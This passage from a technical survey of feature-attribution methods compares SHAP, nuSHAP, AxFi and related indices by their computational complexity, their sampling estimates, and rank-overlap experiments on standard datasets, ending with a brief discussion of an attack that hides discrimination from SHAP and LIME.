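The same proof applies to the Banzhaf value of the sufficiency game, to the Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and responsibility indices, and to AxFi, because these scores are also 0 exactly for irrelevant features. It also rules out fast deterministic estimates with a guaranteed relative error. An estimate within 10% of the true score is 0 exactly when the true score is 0, so computing it would also decide whether the feature is relevant. Estimates with a small absolute error are still possible.

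Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, make the point more generally for databases, where the players are recorded facts and a set of facts is worth 1 if it is enough to produce a given answer to a query. The minimal such sets correspond to sufficient reasons. A fact's score is the sum of the weights of the minimal sets that contain it, and each weight depends on the size of the set. The undivided Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices have this form, with weights of 1 and 1/|S| for a set S.

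These sums are easy to compute for a large class of queries. For a fixed query in this class, each minimal set contains a bounded number of facts, so a program can list all the minimal sets in polynomial time. A classifier's sufficient reasons have no such bound and may contain half the features or more. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that a score for classifiers cannot be tractable if it is 0 for exactly the irrelevant features, because deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. Their argument is right for circuits but does not apply to truth tables or decision trees, where relevance is easy to decide.

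The hardness result applies only to indices that give 0 to every irrelevant feature and to no others. It does not cover the index that gives 1 to necessary features and 0 to all others, because that index also gives 0 to some relevant features. A program can compute this index by changing one feature at a time.

They also prove that each of their weighted sums is the Shapley value of some game. For instance, the undivided Deegan-Packel index is the Shapley value of the game in which a set's value is the number of sufficient reasons it contains. Marques-Silva and colleagues criticize the earlier indices for not being based on Shapley values, but that objection does not hold for the undivided Deegan-Packel index.

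### Where the fast algorithm breaks down

SHAP scores are easy to compute on circuits because an average of averages is again an average. In the average game of instance A from the running example, the worths of the eight feature sets add up to 6, so their mean is 3/4. This mean is also the expected class when each feature independently has the value 1 with probability 3/4, so we can compute it without going through the sets.

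The sufficiency game replaces every worth below 1 with 0. Three of the eight sets are sufficient, so the mean worth is 3/8. Because of this rounding, a program can no longer use the link with expected values and has to count the sufficient sets.

The same-class game involves no rounding, and Létoffé and colleagues show that its Shapley values remain easy to compute on these circuits, even with more than two classes. But it gives irrelevant features nonzero scores, so it does not solve the problem.

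### Truth tables and decision trees

If the classifier is given as a complete truth table, a program can compute all these scores in time polynomial in the table's size. The table has at least 2ⁿ rows for n features, and there are only 2ⁿ sets of features, so the program can check every set against every row within that time.

For decision trees, one can quickly find which scores are 0, but computing the exact Shapley and Banzhaf values of the sufficiency game is still #P-hard. The proof turns each vertex of an arbitrary graph with n vertices into a binary feature and adds one more feature, y. The instance to be explained has the value 1 for every feature. The classifier outputs 0 if y is the only feature with the value 0, or if the only features with the value 0 are those of two vertices joined by an edge. Otherwise it outputs 1. There are few enough class-0 inputs that a small decision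 tree can represent this classifier with a separate path for each.

The contrastive explanations are {y} and the edges of the graph. In the contrastive game, y is therefore a swing player for exactly those sets of points that contain no edge. Its Banzhaf value is the number of such sets divided by 2ⁿ, and counting them is known to be #P-complete. The sufficiency game has the same Banzhaf values because it is the dual of the contrastive game. Adding more features like y gives enough linear equations to extend the argument to Shapley values.

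In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues list the exact computation of these Shapley values as an open research topic and say that nobody has yet devised a polynomial-time algorithm. For decision trees, the construction shows that no such algorithm exists unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

AxFi scores, by contrast, are easy on decision trees. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* gives the following method:

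1. List the contrastive explanations (at most one per leaf).
2. For each contrastive explanation Y, fix all features outside Y at the instance's values and drop the paths that have become impossible.
3. Count the inputs on the remaining paths that lead to another class. The total is the weight w(Y).
4. Put the weights into the formulas for the Shapley or Banzhaf version.

Step 3 does not have to check that an input differs from the instance in every feature of Y. If the input differed in only some of them, those features alone could change the class, so Y would not be minimal.

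The paper also constructs trees on which AxFi has a large advantage over scores that require a list of sufficient reasons. The features come in blocks of three, say a, b and c. The class changes if a and b both change, or if b and c both change. A sufficient reason therefore needs either b or both a and c from every block. With 20 blocks, there are 40 contrastive explanations but 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, more than a million.

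A score can still be easy to compute when the list of reasons is long. In these trees, every feature occurs in exactly half of the reasons, so its Holler-Packel score is 1/2 and can be found without listing them. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of hardness by proving that the Holler-Packel index is #P-hard to compute even when all the contrastive explanations are known.

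| Model | SHAP score | Shapley and Banzhaf, sufficiency game | Responsibility | AxFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | #P-hard | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | polynomial time | #P-hard, and NP-hard to tell from 0 | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The SHAP column assumes that features are independent. The responsibility index is hard to compute for decision trees because the highest score gives the size of the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard to find.

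### Listing explanations until time runs out

A practical approach is to list explanations one by one and calculate scores from those found so far. Yu and colleagues do this for the Holler-Packel index, using the link between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations.

The algorithm computes a minimal set Y that shares a feature with every sufficient reason on its list. If changing the features in Y can change the class, Y is a contrastive explanation. If not, the features outside Y guarantee the class, and the deletion algorithm shrinks them to a sufficient reason. This reason must be new, because it contains no feature from Y, while every earlier reason contains at least one. A run on instance A could go as follows.

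| Proposed set Y | Can changing Y alter the class? | Found | Estimated Holler-Packel scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no | sufficient reason {2,3} | (0, 1, 1) |
| {3} | no | sufficient reason {1,2} | (1/2, 1, 1/2) |
| {2} | yes | contrastive explanation {2} | (1/2, 1, 1/2) |
| {1,3} | yes | contrastive explanation {1,3} | (1/2, 1, 1/2) |

The estimate is exact after two steps, but the algorithm needs two more to confirm that the list is complete. Each new reason must exclude the features in the proposed set, so the early reasons tend to differ from one another, which improves the first estimates. Later in a run, searching for sufficient reasons directly can be faster, so the 2024 version determines during the run when to switch.

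This kind of estimate is available at any time, but it has no error bound. The reasons found so far are not a random sample of all the reasons, so a feature's share among them can be far from its share in the full list.

### Sampling orders with nuSHAP

The nuSHAP program estimates the Shapley values of the sufficiency game by sampling, using Castro, Gómez and Tejada's 2009 algorithm. It draws random orders of the features and, in each order, fixes the features one at a time. Exactly one feature in each order turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. A feature's estimated score is the share of sampled orders in which it does so.

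By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 orders are enough to bring a score within 0.01 of its true value with 95% probability. This is a quarter of the number given earlier for SHAP scores, because contributions now lie between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so a program could also find the decisive feature by binary search, which takes at most five sufficiency tests per order with 20 features.

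For decision trees and for deterministic and decomposable circuits, each test takes polynomial time. This makes it feasible to estimate the scores for these models with small absolute error, even though computing them exactly is hard.

If the program tests sufficiency against the model itself, an irrelevant feature always gets an estimate of exactly 0, however few orders the program samples, because such a feature is never decisive. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that a relevant feature can also get an estimate of 0. Their conclusion that none of the issues found in SHAP scores can occur for Boolean functions is therefore too strong for the estimates.

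For example, suppose that any 11 of 20 features guarantee a class, and so does one particular group of ten together with feature 21. Feature 21 is relevant, but it is decisive in only about one order in 3.9 million, so a sample of a million orders will probably miss it. The error in its score is tiny and will rarely matter for ranking features, but it matters when someone has to prove that a feature plays no part.

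### Testing sufficiency on a sample

For large models, a single sufficiency test may require a slow solver, and nuSHAP needs a great many tests. The program can therefore use the faster test mentioned earlier, which checks only a sample of inputs and their predicted classes. The sample might be the training data or the inputs that the SHAP tool generates.

A set that is sufficient for the model passes this test on every sample. A set that passes may still not be sufficient, because the sample may lack an input that would disprove it. Sampling can therefore overstate the guarantees but cannot understate them.

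A single missing input can change the scores a lot. Instance B of the running example, (1,0,1), has class 0, and its only sufficient reason is {1,2}. Suppose the sample contains every input except (1,1,1). Every sampled input that matches B on features 1 and 3 then has class 0, so {1,3} looks like a second sufficient reason.

| Sufficiency tested on | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
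| the classifier | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| seven of the eight inputs | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The irrelevant feature 3 now has the same score as feature 2. Drawing more orders would not help, since 1/6 is the correct Shapley value for this sample. So the claim that a score of 0 identifies irrelevant features is true only of the sample. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not entirely match those of the model, yet they write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead. That guarantee does not cover their comparison with SHAP, because they computed the nuSHAP scores there from samples.

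### nuSHAP against SHAP

The comparison covers five kinds of model and eleven datasets. The researchers picked 50 random test instances from each dataset, except MNIST (handwritten digits), from which they picked 20. They recorded the inputs that the SHAP tool sampled and gave the same inputs to nuSHAP. They asked for an error of at most 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%.

They compared the top five features with rank-biased overlap. This measure computes the share of features that the two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top five. It then adds up these shares with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.

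The table gives mean overlaps and the mean time per instance. Since SHAP scores can be negative, the researchers ranked features both by signed score and by absolute value. The column for random rankings gives the mean overlap between two random orders of the same number of features.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Overlap, signed | Overlap, absolute | Random rankings | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
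| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 s | 1.5 s |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 s | 1.5 s |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 s | 4.5 s |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |
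| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 s | 2.9 s |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 s | 2.7 s |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 s | 4.5 s |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

The two tools' rankings are close to identical on iris, and their overlap on spambase is more than ten times what chance would produce. The figures for clean1 and connect-4 are low but still well above the random level. Marques-Silva and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" between the tools, a description that fits only MNIST.

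The overlap cannot reach 1, although they also find it surprising that it never does. The five weights add up to 31/32, so two identical top fives get about 0.97. With only four features, as in iris, the maximum is about 0.94. The highest overlaps were 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so at least one instance in each of these datasets had perfect agreement.

Intermediate values are easy to misread because first place carries half of the weight. If two rankings have the same top five features in the same order except that the first two are swapped, the overlap is 0.47 instead of 0.97. If they share the first feature and none of the other four, it is 0.69.

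Ties can also lower the overlap. In the sufficiency game for B, features 1 and 2 have the same score, so a program has to choose arbitrarily which to rank first. SHAP ranks feature 2 first by absolute value. The overlap of the two rankings is 0.88, the maximum for three features, if the program also ranks feature 2 first, and 0.38 if it ranks feature 1 first.

The results for corral and mux6 are the easiest to interpret because estimation errors can explain little of the disagreement. Both datasets have six binary features and therefore only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained almost all of them. The SHAP tool also used its exact method here. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from ties and from the different definitions of importance.

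On MNIST, nuSHAP had about 2,930 sampled inputs for 784 pixels. With so few inputs, a few pixels may be enough to distinguish the image from every sampled input in another class. If each pixel excluded half of the remaining inputs, 12 pixels would be enough. Many small sets of pixels may therefore look sufficient in the sample, although fixing them does not guarantee the network's prediction on other inputs. The scores always add up to 1, so the average pixel scores about 0.0013, which is less than the permitted error of 0.0015. The actual errors for such small scores are probably much smaller, but the stated guarantee is too loose to distinguish typical pixels from one another.

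nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets, including the ones where SHAP took longest. However, it worked from a sample that the SHAP tool had already drawn, so its times may leave out part of the work that a user would have to do. Three different SHAP methods also appear in the table, which makes it hard to see how SHAP's running time grows with the number of features.

### AxFi, the Deegan-Packel index and SHAP

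*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* compares three kinds of scores on ten datasets, again with 50 test instances each. Two of the datasets, Openstack and Qt, are for predicting which program changes will introduce bugs. The boosted tree models have 20 trees of depth 3 per class. For the two regression trees, the researchers treated outputs within 1.5 of the prediction as equal to it.

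The table shows mean overlaps for the Shapley version of AxFi, the Deegan-Packel index computed from sufficient reasons, and the absolute values of the SHAP scores.

| Dataset | Model | AxFi time | Deegan-Packel time | SHAP time | AxFi and Deegan-Packel | AxFi and SHAP | Deegan-Packel and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | classification tree | 0.006 s | 0.020 s | 26.251 s | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
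| COMPAS | classification tree | 0.004 s | 0.013 s | 4.875 s | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Recidivism | classification tree | 0.009 s | 0.039 s | 25.979 s | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Auto-MPG | regression tree | 0.002 s | 0.003 s | 1.506 s | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Boston house prices | regression tree | 0.002 s | 0.004 s | 17.383 s | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | boosted trees | 0.969 s | 0.846 s | 0.001 s | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
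| Vehicle | boosted trees | 492.592 s | 432.669 s | 0.001 s | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Wine | boosted trees | 0.473 s | 0.457 s | 0.001 s | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Openstack | logistic regression | 0.262 s | 0.049 s | 0.017 s | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qt | logistic regression | 0.324 s | 0.053 s | 0.022 s | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The researchers had to use KernelSHAP on single trees because TreeSHAP does not support trees from the software they used for training. This is the only reason SHAP looks very slow on those trees. On boosted trees, SHAP took a thousandth of a second, so the times for single trees do not show that AxFi is faster than a suitable SHAP algorithm.

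Scores based on explanations can take a long time to compute. On the Vehicle dataset, AxFi needed over eight minutes per instance, or almost seven hours for all 50. The Deegan-Packel index took nearly as long, so finding the explanations probably took up most of the time. For logistic regression, AxFi took five or six times as long as the Deegan-Packel index. AxFi also has to estimate a weight for each contrastive explanation, and the researchers drew 5,000 inputs for each weight.

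The Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi almost always agreed. Their mean overlap was 0.97, the value for identical top-five lists, on seven of the ten datasets, 0.96 on Adult and 0.95 on Diabetes. We would expect this agreement if most contrastive explanations are small, since the two versions treat explanations with one or two features the same way. Vehicle was the exception, with a mean of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.09. For most of these models, the choice of characteristic function mattered much more than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf.

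The mean overlap between AxFi and SHAP was also lower when SHAP scores were ranked with their signs rather than by absolute value. It fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on Diabetes and from 0.59 to 0.26 on COMPAS. AxFi scores are never negative, so a strong feature with a negative SHAP score can rank first by AxFi and last by signed SHAP.

The paper looks more closely at one instance from the Recidivism data, which is about whether released prisoners reoffend. The Banzhaf version of AxFi, the Deegan-Packel index and SHAP all rank the same four features highest, though in different orders: age, prison violations, earlier convictions, and whether the crime was against property. SHAP gives almost no weight to being married, to a crime against a person, or to months served, while the other two scores give each of them some weight. AxFi ranks being married above months served, and the Deegan-Packel index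 does the reverse.

### What disagreement can and cannot show

Low overlap with nuSHAP does not show that SHAP misleads, though Marques-Silva and colleagues take it as evidence that it does. AxFi and the Deegan-Packel index both come from logic-based explanations, and in both, a score of 0 means that the feature is irrelevant. Yet their mean overlap on the Wine data is only 0.08, while two random rankings of its 13 features would average 0.14. If low overlap with a logic-based score proved that a ranking was misleading, the AxFi and Deegan-Packel rankings would both be misleading.

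On Auto-MPG, the Deegan-Packel index agrees more with SHAP than with AxFi, so a score's origin in logic doesn't determine how it ranks features. Logic guarantees which features score 0, but not the order of the relevant features.

An overlap figure also doesn't separate harmful differences from harmless ones. It falls when SHAP puts an irrelevant feature in the top five, but also when SHAP only replaces one relevant feature there with another. The main complaint against SHAP is that it can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A direct test would count how often this happens, with sufficiency checked against the model. Huang and Marques-Silva did this for their small trees and decision diagrams. For the larger models here, the same count would be more informative than the overlap.

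Another test has the same limitation. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey compared exact Holler-Packel scores with their own estimates and with the scores from SHAP and LIME, another widely used attribution tool. Their estimates were closer to the exact scores than either tool's, in both size and ranking of features. This is good evidence that the estimates work, but it does not count against SHAP, which is not designed to estimate the share of sufficient reasons that contain a feature.

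A more convincing test uses a classifier whose behaviour is known in advance, so that the right answer does not depend on a definition of importance. *Axiomatic Aggregations* did this with an attack designed to fool SHAP and LIME. The attacker builds a classifier that uses a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but switches to a harmless feature when it detects the artificial inputs that these tools generate. The tools can therefore miss the discrimination. The three indices built from sufficient reasons were robust to the attack. This is an advantage over SHAP for an auditor looking for hidden discrimination, provided that the sufficient reasons are computed from the model itself. If they are computed from a sample that lacks the inputs revealing the discrimination, the sensitive feature could still be missed.
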